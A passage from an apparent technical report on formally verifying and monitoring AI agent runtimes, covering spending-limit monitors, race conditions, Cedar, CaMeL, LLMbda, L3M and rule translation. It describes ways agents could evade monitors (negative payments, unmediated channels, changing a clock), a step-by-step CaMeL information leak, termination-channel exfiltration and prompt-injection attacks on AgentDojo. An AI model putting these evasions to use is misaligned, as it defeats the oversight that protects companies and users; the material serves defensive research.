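The induction only limits *spent*, a number in the monitor's memory, but the company cares about the money that leaves its account. The monitor therefore has to reject negative amounts. The induction would work without that check, because a negative payment only lowers *spent*. But a request to pay −$500 would lower the total without bringing in any money, and the agent could then spend $500 more than the limit. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, had a similar bug. When an agent handed part of its budget to another agent, the library subtracted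 that amount from the first agent's budget. It accepted negative amounts, so handing over −$50 would have raised a budget of $100 to $150.

### Two payments at once

The proof also assumes that the monitor finishes with one request before it starts on the next. Suppose the limit is $1,000, *spent* is 600, and the agent requests two payments of $300 at the same moment:

1. The monitor reads 600 for the first payment and allows it, because 900 ≤ 1000.
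2. Before recording that payment, it reads 600 for the second and allows it too.
3. Both payments go out, and the company has spent $1,200.

If the monitor then records each payment by writing 600 + 300, *spent* will be 900, so the record won't show the problem either.

The fix is to make the check and the update atomic, so that nothing can happen between them. The monitor locks the total, checks it, adds the $300 and unlocks it, all before contacting the bank. When it checks the second payment, the total is already $900, so it blocks the request because another $300 would bring the total to $1,200, above the $1,000 limit. If the bank rejects the first payment, the monitor can subtract that $300 from the total. If the outcome is unknown, it should leave the amount in the total. *Agent libOS* follows this approach by reserving the most that an operation could use. If the outcome is unclear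 and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reservation as used.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the bug with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units for model calls. Each call used 23 units. Without a lock, all three agents passed the check before any of them recorded its usage, and together they used 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, no trial went over budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they don't measure how often the bug occurs in practice. However, 11 entries in Khan's catalogue of budget problems in agent frameworks follow the same pattern.

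Reservations can leave part of the budget unused. Khan's locked version reserved 31 units per call, so only one agent could run, although two calls would have used only 46 together. Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that gives each agent its own share in advance. The compiler rejects code in which two agents use the same share, so programmers find this mistake before the program runs.

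### What the proof assumes about the runtime

Even with an atomic update, the limit on real spending depends on how the monitor connects to the rest of the system.

Every payment has to pass through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor can fully enforce that rule only if it recognizes every way to send a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. The invoice agent might be able to pay through the bank's website or by running a script that contacts the bank directly. A monitor that reads only the command that starts the script would miss the payment.

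The monitor also has to check the same request that the bank receives. If the monitor reads "300" as dollars and the payment tool sends 300 euros, spending can exceed the limit even though every check passed. The same can happen if another program changes the amount after the check.

Finally, the monitor's total has to be correct. It will be too low if the monitor misses a colleague's payments that count towards the same limit, or if a rollback restores an old value. The agent must also be unable to change the total, which Schneider calls isolation. The monitor can't rely on success messages from tools alone. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design program that reports a successful save although the channel it was supposed to widen is still 1.5 mm wide. For a spending limit, the safest approach is to count a payment as soon as the monitor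 authorises it. If the payment then fails, the total is too high, which wastes some of the allowance but can't cause overspending.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

The spending limit is a safety property. Any run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can put it right. More exactly, a rule *P* is a safety property if

every run σ that violates *P* has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ violates *P*

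"Never pay the same invoice twice" is another example. The agent breaks this rule when it makes the second payment, and a refund doesn't change that.

"Eventually finish the task" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. After 10,000 useless steps, the agent might finish on the next one, so the monitor can never detect a violation at any step.

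Schneider proved that a monitor that only watches a run and halts it can enforce only safety properties. This is because the monitor can't see future actions, so it has to halt a run as soon as the actions so far break the rule, even if a later action would have repaired the violation. It also has to halt every bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't force a delivery, because the seller can stop acting.

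Even some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the agent. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because it is violated at a definite moment, but the deadline still passes if the agent is halted. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user waits for a resource. If the limit is counted in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

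A single run can't show whether an email reveals a key, because that depends on whether the email would have been different if the key had been different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule about secrets, such as Cordon's ban on sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination.

Other rules depend on judgement. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. The monitor enforcing this rule needs a judge to decide whether a text contains personal data, and any such judge will make mistakes. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. A proof about the monitor can then guarantee only that the monitor follows the judge's decisions.

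#### Monitors that delay actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that suppress an action, let the program continue as if it had happened, and insert it later. Suppose a ledger entry must follow every payment. This isn't a safety property, because a payment without an entry breaks the rule only until the agent writes one. A monitor that can only halt the run would have to stop every payment, but one that can delay actions holds the payment until the agent has written the entry, then releases both. Atomix and Cordon delay actions in much the same way.

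Ray shows that this advantage disappears if the monitor must decide on each irreversible action immediately. For example, a rule might require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. Ligatti and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply.

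Holding actions back doesn't make the agent finish its work either. If the agent never writes the ledger entry, the payment never goes out, so the agent follows the rule but Northgate doesn't get paid. A monitor that blocked everything would enforce every spending limit, so a safety proof is no evidence that the agent is useful.

### Writing rules about sequences

Engineers often write rules about the order of actions in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The rule against paying twice under one approval is

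G( pay(*k*) → X G ¬pay(*k*) ) for every approval *k*

G means "at every step from here on", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". The rule means that once the agent pays under approval *k*, it never pays under *k* again. A second payment under A-17 breaks the rule, so a monitor can block it. *k* can stand for any approval, including ones that didn't exist when the engineer wrote the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded agent runs using a form of temporal logic that supports such variables.

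Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give a rule that a monitor can't enforce in this way:

G( search → F cite )

F means "now or at some later step", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The software adds each proposed tool call to the trace and can block it if it would definitely break a rule. But a citation could still come later in the run, so the software checks this rule only when the run has ended.

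Rules about what must already have happened are easier to enforce. Kamath and colleagues wrote one that lets a shop's customer-service agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer by email, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer. The monitor needs the shop's records as well as the trace to check this. When a language model was used to judge the agent's behaviour instead, the agent gave order details to a customer it hadn't identified.

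### Proof, model checking and runtime verification

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Every run of the system as described, of any length | Whether the real software matches the description |
| Model checking | Every run of a finite description, or every run up to a fixed length | Longer runs, if there is a length limit, and whether the software matches |
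| Runtime verification | One run of the real software | Every other run |

The induction for the spending limit is an example of theorem proving. It covers infinitely many runs at once, but somebody has to find the proof. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write their proofs and used Lean to check them.

In model checking, a program tries every possibility. Each of the two $300 payments involves a check and then an update, and these four operations can happen in six orders. In two of them, one payment finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both checks read 600 and the company overspends. A model checker would try the six orders and report one of the bad ones, so model checking is a good way to find bugs of this kind.

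However, the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of tool calls. Metere considers agents with up to ten permitted kinds of action, plus one category for everything else. Eight tool calls allow 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can check. Sixteen calls allow about 4.6 × 10¹⁶. A check that stops at eight calls also can't rule out a violation at the ninth.

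Runtime verification checks a single run, as it happens or afterwards, and needs no description of how the model works. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes this method as trading coverage for practicality. Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* adds that proofs and model checking usually apply to a simplified description of a system, while checking the actual run can detect where the real software may behave differently. A verified monitor combines the two approaches, since it checks each real action while a proof covers the monitor's own logic.

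### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, including agents.

A spending example shows why this limit exists. Suppose a tool could correctly determine whether any given program will ever spend more than $1,000. For any program *Q* that makes no payments, one can write a new program that runs *Q* and then pays $2,000. The new program overspends exactly when *Q* finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

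This rules out a tool that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one, such as the spending monitor. The monitor also means we don't need to know whether *Q* ever finishes. If the new program can reach the bank only through the monitor, the $2,000 payment will fail either way.

Engineers can also restrict the language in which they write rules. Ray examined whether an algorithm can always determine if a rule could ever block anything. No algorithm can do this if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero. If counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, an algorithm can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. This more limited language can still express a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, or a daily spending limit for each recipient. The daily limit needs a clock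 that the agent can't change, because otherwise the agent could move the date forward and start a new allowance.

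## What do the machine-checked proofs about agent runtimes cover?

A reader can check the spending-limit proof by hand. Proofs about a whole runtime are far longer, so researchers check them with Lean or a similar program. Even a checked proof may describe only a simplified model of the software that companies install. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that one agent design never breaks its declared rules, whatever the agents propose. Sterling still advises developers to add a separate monitor for the same violations the proof rules out, because real software has bugs.

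### Shepherd: a small model beside the real runtime

Yu and colleagues defined a small abstract machine in Lean, but did not verify Shepherd itself, which is an ordinary Python program. The machine runs programs in a simplified language and keeps a trace of their effects. When a program requests an effect, a handler either answers and lets the program continue, or aborts it.

One of the Lean theorems is that the machine only ever appends to a trace. If *t* is the trace before some steps and *t′* the trace after them, then

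*t′* = *t* ++ *r* for some list of new records *r*

where ++ joins two lists. Once the machine has recorded the $500 payment to Northgate, none of its later steps can remove that record. But the theorem concerns the machine's rules and not the disk, so it offers no protection against an employee who edits the log file.

A second theorem shows that replaying a branch is sound when the fork has a single child. In the model, replaying a branch means repeating exactly the records that came after the fork. The theorem could apply to one branch in which an agent pays in two instalments, but not to a replay of that branch together with another in which the agent makes a single payment. It also doesn't prove that Shepherd's own replay code follows the model.

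Further theorems connect the simplified language to the machine. To show which of them apply to a run, Yu and colleagues attach a label to it:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| runtime_only | No proof applies. Ordinary Python runs get this label by default |
| reference_validated | A checking program accepted the trace, but no Lean theorem covers the run |
| forward_simulation | Any result the program can reach under the language's rules, the machine can reach too |
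| semantic_adequacy | As above, and a restricted form of the converse also holds |

A run gets the strongest label only if it finished and the checker reran the same fixed program and got exactly the same trace. The label comes with a hash that covers the program, the trace and the checker, so nobody can move it to another run unnoticed.

The invoice agent would get the weakest label, because the proofs exclude nearly everything it does. Yu and colleagues say the proofs don't cover model outputs, the model provider's software, ordinary Python control flow, shell commands, file changes, sandboxes, storage of the trace, scheduling, cancellation, retries, crash recovery or replay of several branches. Shepherd's experiments with supervision, workflow repair and training therefore relied on testing. One test rolled back files of different sizes 12 times, and the restored files matched the originals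 every time. The Lean model defines precisely what a trace and a replay should be, which helps anyone who builds or tests such a runtime, but it doesn't guarantee that the Python code behaves that way.

### Cedar: testing the real code against the model

Amazon's developers use extensive testing to narrow this gap for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a user or program to perform an action on a resource, under stated conditions. For example, one policy could permit the invoice agent to call the payment tool for amounts up to $500, and another could forbid all payments to suppliers under investigation.

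Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved that it denies every request that no policy permits. They also proved that a matching "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" policy. If a "forbid" policy blocks payments to a supplier under investigation, a carelessly added "permit" policy can't reopen them. Another proof covers Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it can't cause certain errors, such as comparing a number with a piece of text.

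Companies run a faster version of Cedar written in Rust, which the proofs don't cover. The developers compare it with the Lean model by differential random testing:

1. A program generates random policies and requests.
2. The Rust code and the Lean model each evaluate them.
3. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong, and a developer investigates.

In 2024, the Cedar team reported finding four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. It also reported finding 21 more in various parts of Cedar through random tests, which compared the Rust code with the model and checked parts outside the model. Random tests can't try every input, so the Rust code could still differ from the model in rare cases.

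Amazon also uses Cedar for agents. In its AgentCore service, a gateway between agents and their tools checks each tool call against Cedar policies. Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. To enforce a total spending limit or a single-use approval, the surrounding software has to keep the running total or the list of used approvals and supply it with each request. Cedar's proofs don't cover that software.

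### LLMbda: keeping secrets out of public outputs

An access rule can control where an email goes, but not whether its wording reveals a secret. Suppose the invoice agent can read the company's bank balance, which is secret, and sends emails to Northgate, which are public. To check for a leak, compare two runs that differ only in the balance:

| | Balance | Email to Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| First run | $90,000 | "We will pay on Friday." |
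| Second run | $90 | "We need more time." |

Neither email mentions the balance, but Northgate can infer something about it from the wording. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that two runs that differ only in their secrets have the same public outputs. The same idea applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, anything the system labels as trusted, such as the payee, must be the same in both.

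#### A leak in CaMeL

A program can enforce noninterference by attaching a label such as "secret" to each value and copying that label to anything computed from the value. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, does this for agents. One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but can only return values to the program. CaMeL's interpreter tracks the labels while the program runs and blocks tool calls that would break its policies.

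CaMeL has no noninterference proof, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a leak based on an example from the 1970s. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Set the variables *tmp* and *rich* to true. Both are public.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email to the attacker.

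The email goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case, step 2 makes *tmp* secret and step 3 does nothing. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when it carries out an assignment, so *rich* stays public and CaMeL allows the email.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to prevent such leaks. Its programs can prompt a model, branch or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Tools can check the labels of their inputs, as in CaMeL, so the language also gives CaMeL-style agents a formal basis. The main theorem, checked in Lean, is that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference.

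#### What an observer can still learn

The theorem is termination-insensitive, which means it allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes. Suppose a program tells the model that *x* is false, then, if a secret balance is high, tells it that *x* is true, and finally asks for *x*. When the balance is high, LLMbda stops the program before it sends the second message, because a secret determines whether a public conversation changes. When the balance is low, the program finishes, so an observer can learn whether the balance is high by seeing whether the program stopped.

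A one-bit leak rarely matters on its own, but CaMeL's retry loop is outside its label tracking, so an attacker could trigger repeated retries and learn the whole balance one bit at a time. In LLMbda, developers can write the retry loop in the language itself, where the theorem covers it.

The theorem also has to allow for chance, because a model can word the same email differently each time. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with visible result *q*. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may stop early or never finish. The theorem is equivalent to

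Σ max(*μ*(*q*), *ν*(*q*)) ≤ 1, summed over all visible results *q*

Suppose the agent writes "Received" with probability 0.7 and "Thanks" with probability 0.3 when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, and LLMbda stops the program the rest of the time. The larger probabilities for each message add up to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The theorem allows this because the runs differ only in how often they finish. If the probabilities for the high balance were 0.3 and 0.7, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the theorem would exclude this case because the balance affects the wording. If the program always finishes for both balances, the probabilities must be identical.

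To prove this, Garby and colleagues imagine a third program that skips every computation involving hidden data and uses an empty value instead. It behaves the same for both balances because it never uses them. A skipped computation can't stop the program, so its probability of producing each visible result is at least as large as the real programs' probabilities, *μ* and *ν*. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

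#### From the theorem to a working agent

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean and proved correct the same function that runs the agent. They model the language model as an arbitrary probability distribution over responses to a conversation, so they don't assume that it behaves well, but they do assume that its responses depend only on the conversation. The proof doesn't cover the code that sends requests over the internet, and developers have to label their data correctly and put checks in the right tools. LLMbda also treats all data sources as part of the program, which is a limitation for an agent that uses a real bank.

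Sometimes an agent has to act on untrusted data, such as the amount on an invoice. LLMbda has an "endorse" operation that relabels such data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't leak secrets. However, endorsing a value removes the protection against injected instructions for that value.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. This part pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks, and they ran every combination three times. Randori first runs its program on a simulated bank, so that errors from real, untrusted data don't affect how it rewrites the program. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't complete, so CaMeL's totals are smaller.

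| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |

Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But CaMeL resisted nearly as large a share with its policy checks off, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much security label tracking adds. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program would never call anyway. Task completion is more informative. With checks on, Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, whose checks blocked many legitimate ones. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 19 to 27 points either way. Endorsement accounts for some of Randori's advantage. Without it, the completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75.0% to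 62.5%.

Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the agent endorsed the attacker's text, explicitly marking it as trusted.

### L3M: permissions that only get narrower

LLMbda tracks what data can influence, while L3M, a runtime from Amazon, limits which parts of a computer an agent can reach. Eisenach, George and colleagues (*L3M*, 2026) wrote the runtime in Lean and assume that an attacker already controls the model's requests.

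Every tool in L3M has a type that lists the kinds of effect it can have, such as reading files or using the network. Each operation also requires a capability token, a value that carries specific limits, such as a list of permitted hosts. If the type of a web-fetching tool mentions only the network, code in it that tries to write a file won't compile. The invoice agent's permissions would work as follows:

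1. A person writes a grant that covers the invoice folder and the bank's address.
2. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in the grant and none for any other.
3. The runtime offers the model only the tools that these tokens allow.
4. Each tool call includes its token, and the code that contacts the operating system checks the target against it.

An instruction hidden in an invoice could make the model request a page from another website, but the agent has no token for that address. The instruction could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier, because the grant covers the bank.

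An agent can also start helper agents, each with its own grant. L3M refuses any request for a grant wider than the parent's, and Lean has checked that a helper's initial grant never exceeds its parent's. For helpers of helpers, Eisenach and colleagues have a Lean counterexample to the simplest statement, that no helper's grant exceeds the one stored for the first agent. It fails because a helper may also use its parent's own Git branches, which the stored grant doesn't list. The theorem they proved allows for these branches but doesn't cover permissions that a person grants later.

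Parents also lend their helpers a limited number of model calls. For a single round of loans, the theorem is

Σ *cᵢ* + *a* ≤ *p*

where *cᵢ* is the limit of helper *i*, *a* is what the parent has left and *p* is the parent's original limit. A parent with 1,000 calls could lend 300 and 400 and keep 300. The proof doesn't yet cover a whole run with further loans and returned calls.

Another theorem concerns rollback. If the runtime saved a file before an edit, undoing the edit restores exactly the bytes that were there, assuming Git returns what the runtime stored. The theorem doesn't apply to effects outside the computer.

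Each of these theorems covers one check in the code that actually runs, and none establishes that a whole session is safe. A program that inspects the code during compilation, rather than a proof, prevents tools from forging tokens. L3M also depends on the correctness of the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code, several other programs and the model provider's interface. The confinement argument does not cover an agent with access to the unrestricted shell.

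L3M's restrictions make agents less capable. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 Terminal-Bench tasks. In L3M, it solved 27.0% when every tool was either reversible or limited by a token, and 41.7% when it could also use a shell without review. It solved 59.5% in Claude Code with all permission checks off. The gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code is partly due to L3M's instructions and context management, which they haven't yet tuned.

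### Checking skills and workflows before they run

Other methods check the instructions that an agent will follow. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a particular job, which an agent loads when it needs them. Metere proposes that each skill declare its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, and come with evidence that it uses no others. The property, called capability containment, is

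*C*(*τ*) ⊆ *D* for every session *τ*

where *C*(*τ*) is the set of capabilities that appear in the session's trace and *D* is the declared set.

Three methods supply the evidence. A program analyses the skill's scripts without running them and computes every capability they could use. A type checker rejects tool calls that would need an undeclared capability. A solver searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that would break the rule. The runtime can recheck this evidence when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to trust the skill's author. The software is written in JavaScript and has 53 tests. A proof in Lean or a similar system is optional, so a skill can get the highest rating without one.

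The property compares only kinds of capability, not their targets, so a skill that declares network access satisfies it no matter which website it contacts. For the invoice agent, a rule this broad would permit payments to anyone. The definition also counts requests that the runtime refused. Under a literal reading, a hijacked model could break the rule just by asking for an undeclared capability, unless the type checker rejects the request before it enters the trace.

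*Lean4Agent* checks the plan that connects an agent's steps. In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, each step of a workflow has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. A language model writes these conditions from the workflow's instructions. The checks then have three layers:

1. Lean checks the workflow's structure. If the payment step needs a payee but no earlier step provides one, the check fails.
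2. Lean checks that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps should have established.
3. After a run, the system checks whether each step met its postconditions, to find where a failure began. It uses Lean for exact conditions, Python programs for others, and a language model for conditions that exist only in ordinary language.

The second layer makes the strong assumption that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postconditions. The model may not do so every time. A workflow that passes is therefore consistent, but the agent can still fail at any step. The conditions may also be wrong, since a language model wrote them.

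Wang and colleagues tested the checks with five models on 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. On the programming problems, workflows that passed the checks scored on average 14.80% higher than those that failed, and on the questions they scored 9.07% higher. The checks can therefore help developers choose between workflows. A companion method uses the third layer to find and rewrite the faulty step, which improved programming results by a further 7.47%. The method then retries the same problem and can use error messages from the tests, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

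### What proofs cost now

For decades, machine-checked proofs took so much work that developers wrote them only for small, critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

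Later work also removed the compiler from seL4's trusted base on RISC-V processors. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that a faulty compiler could still have turned correct C code into an insecure program. The developers therefore extended the proof to the compiled machine code. According to the project's own page, seL4's verified code has had no functional-correctness defects since 2009.

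Language models have made proofs much cheaper to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an especially suitable task for them, because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof and the model can simply try again. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes how the project worked:

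1. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes.
2. It turned these tests into mathematical specifications.
3. It wrote proofs about the compiled RISC-V machine code, covering 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.
4. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked that the proofs met the specifications.

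The proofs show, for example, that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary fuzz tests can't establish this, because they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. One bug the project found in an image decoder occurs only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another, in decompression code, could make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude repaired some of the bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

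The guarantees cover single-threaded, statically linked programs (which include all their library code in one file) in a model of Linux. They are also much narrower than seL4's. A decompression library that never crashes but returns the wrong data could meet a specification like this one, but not one that requires functional correctness. The effort behind these proofs therefore isn't directly comparable to the 20 person-years for seL4. Still, writing proofs for 123 libraries by hand would hardly have been practical.

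Agent runtimes depend on large amounts of ordinary code to read files and contact other computers, and proofs that are easier to produce could reduce how much of that code has to be trusted without proof. Even Lean programs depend on unverified code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a bug in the software that runs them. Somebody also has to state what each program should do, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. Claude could derive its specifications from existing fuzz tests, but few companies have anything similar for their payment rules.

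The table compares what each project proved or checked with what it assumes.

| System | Property | What the proof or check covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | Traces only grow; replay of a single child branch is sound | A small model in Lean | The Python runtime behaves like the model |
| Cedar | Requests need a permission, and "forbid" overrides "permit" | A Lean model, which developers test against the Rust code | The two versions agree on untested inputs; every tool call passes through the gateway |
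| LLMbda | Secrets don't affect public outputs, except through whether a run finishes | The interpreter that runs the agent | Developers label data correctly; the model's responses depend only on the conversation |
| L3M | Helpers' permissions stay within limits; undoing a saved edit restores the file | Individual checks in the running code | The build prevents forged tokens; Git, Linux and the compiler work correctly |
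| Agent skills | A skill uses only the kinds of capability it declares | Scripts, tool calls and call sequences of limited length; a Lean proof is optional | The runtime intercepts every tool call; the analysis of scripts misses nothing |
| Lean4Agent | Each step's preconditions follow from earlier steps | A description of the workflow | The model can carry out each step; the written conditions are right |
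| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification requires | C code and, on RISC-V, the compiled program | The hardware works correctly |
| The 123 libraries | Test programs don't crash with memory errors on inputs up to a set size | Compiled RISC-V code | The model of Linux is accurate; programs are single-threaded and statically linked |

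## Are the rules right, and do agents still finish their work under them?

Even when a proof shows that a monitor enforces a rule, the rule may differ from what the company meant, and an agent that has to follow it may be unable to finish its work.

### One instruction, two rules

Suppose a company tells its customer-service agent, "Do not contact customers without approval." An engineer could turn this into either of two formal rules, where *m* is a message, *c* is a customer and "Once" means "at this step or an earlier one":

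- **Rule A:** G( send(*m*, *c*) → Once approve(*c*) )
- **Rule B:** G( send(*m*, *c*) → Once approve(*m*, *c*) )

Under Rule A, a manager has to approve contact with the customer. Under Rule B, a manager has to approve each message. The two rules disagree about this run:

1. A manager approves an email telling a customer called Dana that an order will be late. This also counts as approval to contact Dana.
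2. The agent sends the email.
3. Dana doesn't reply, so the agent sends a second email offering a 20% discount.

Rule A allows Step 3, but Rule B forbids it. If the manager meant Rule B, the agent could still offer a discount nobody approved, even after an engineer had proved that a monitor enforces Rule A on every run. A monitor for Rule B would delay routine follow-ups if the manager meant Rule A.

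"Approval" could also mean the customer's own consent, and "contact" might or might not include answering a customer who wrote first. The same problem arose with *LTLGuard* (2026), a tool that uses small language models to write temporal logic. Some of its test requirements had several plausible translations that weren't equivalent.

### How often do models translate correctly?

Few managers can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models as translators. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) is a benchmark that asks models to translate descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a program called a planner then looks for a solution. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations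 were correct.

GPT-4o, given no examples, got the lower score. The higher score came from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task. These are results for only two models, both from 2024, so they don't show the range across the field.

Two PDDL files can look different and describe the same puzzle. Zuo and colleagues therefore converted each file into a graph of objects and facts, added every fact that the goal implied, and checked whether the model's graph matched the correct one. Simpler checks would have missed most of the errors. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but most represented a different problem from the one the model was given. A company that tested only whether its rules load and run could miss the same kind of error. Many of the errors were fairly mechanical. The models often added object types that these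 versions of the puzzles don't use, probably because they had seen other versions in training.

Models from 2026 do far better on this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues ran three models on 60 of the benchmark's problems in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), and let each model revise its answer up to twice after automatic feedback.

| Model | Correct, with no example | Correct, with one worked example |
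|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored close to what GPT-4o did in 2024, so the 60 problems probably weren't much easier than the full set. But the descriptions in this benchmark are tidy and already resemble PDDL. Rosa and colleagues also tested 60 harder problems that involve time or quantities. Of the files from the two stronger models, 93 to 100% passed all the automatic checks, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference file. A file that fails this strict comparison may still be faithful to the description, so the true accuracy is unknown.

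Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that colleagues at their company had written informally, mostly without knowing PDDL. The models handled 92 to 96% correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary, and the right response was to say so. Each model instead produced a formal goal for two to four of these 45. Such an error is harder to notice than a refusal. For example, if a company's payment software doesn't record who ordered the goods, nobody can formalise "no one may approve an invoice for goods they ordered", but a model might still produce a rule that looks reasonable and restricts something else.

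Planning goals are also simpler than safety rules, because a goal describes one final state, while a rule has to cover every step of every run. In LTLGuard's tests with temporal logic, the small model Qwen2.5-14B was right 78.6% of the time in its best configuration and 68.5% of the time on its own.

### Checking a rule before it takes effect

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two checks for policies that a model has translated into rules. Coverage means every requirement in the written policy has at least one rule. Faithfulness means every rule has a basis in the policy. Software can then search the rules for contradictions and surprising conditions under which an action is allowed.

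A second model can do some of this checking. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions and policy documents while another criticises the rules. On the MedAgentBench benchmark, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. But rules that cover more of the policy can still be wrong, and a model can be a poor critic. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 translations by hand, they found that their model critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

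A person who knows what the policy means therefore has to check the rules, preferably without having to read logic. There are several ways to make this easier:

- **Reviewed templates.** Experts write a small set of rule patterns, such as "each [action] needs approval for that [item]", and check them once. The manager or the model only fills in the blanks. Rules A and B would be separate templates, so somebody would have to choose between them. A policy that fits no template still needs an expert.
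- **Clarifying questions.** The translator asks about ambiguous words before it writes a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, describe tools that do this, but report that errors persist when requirements are new or ambiguous.
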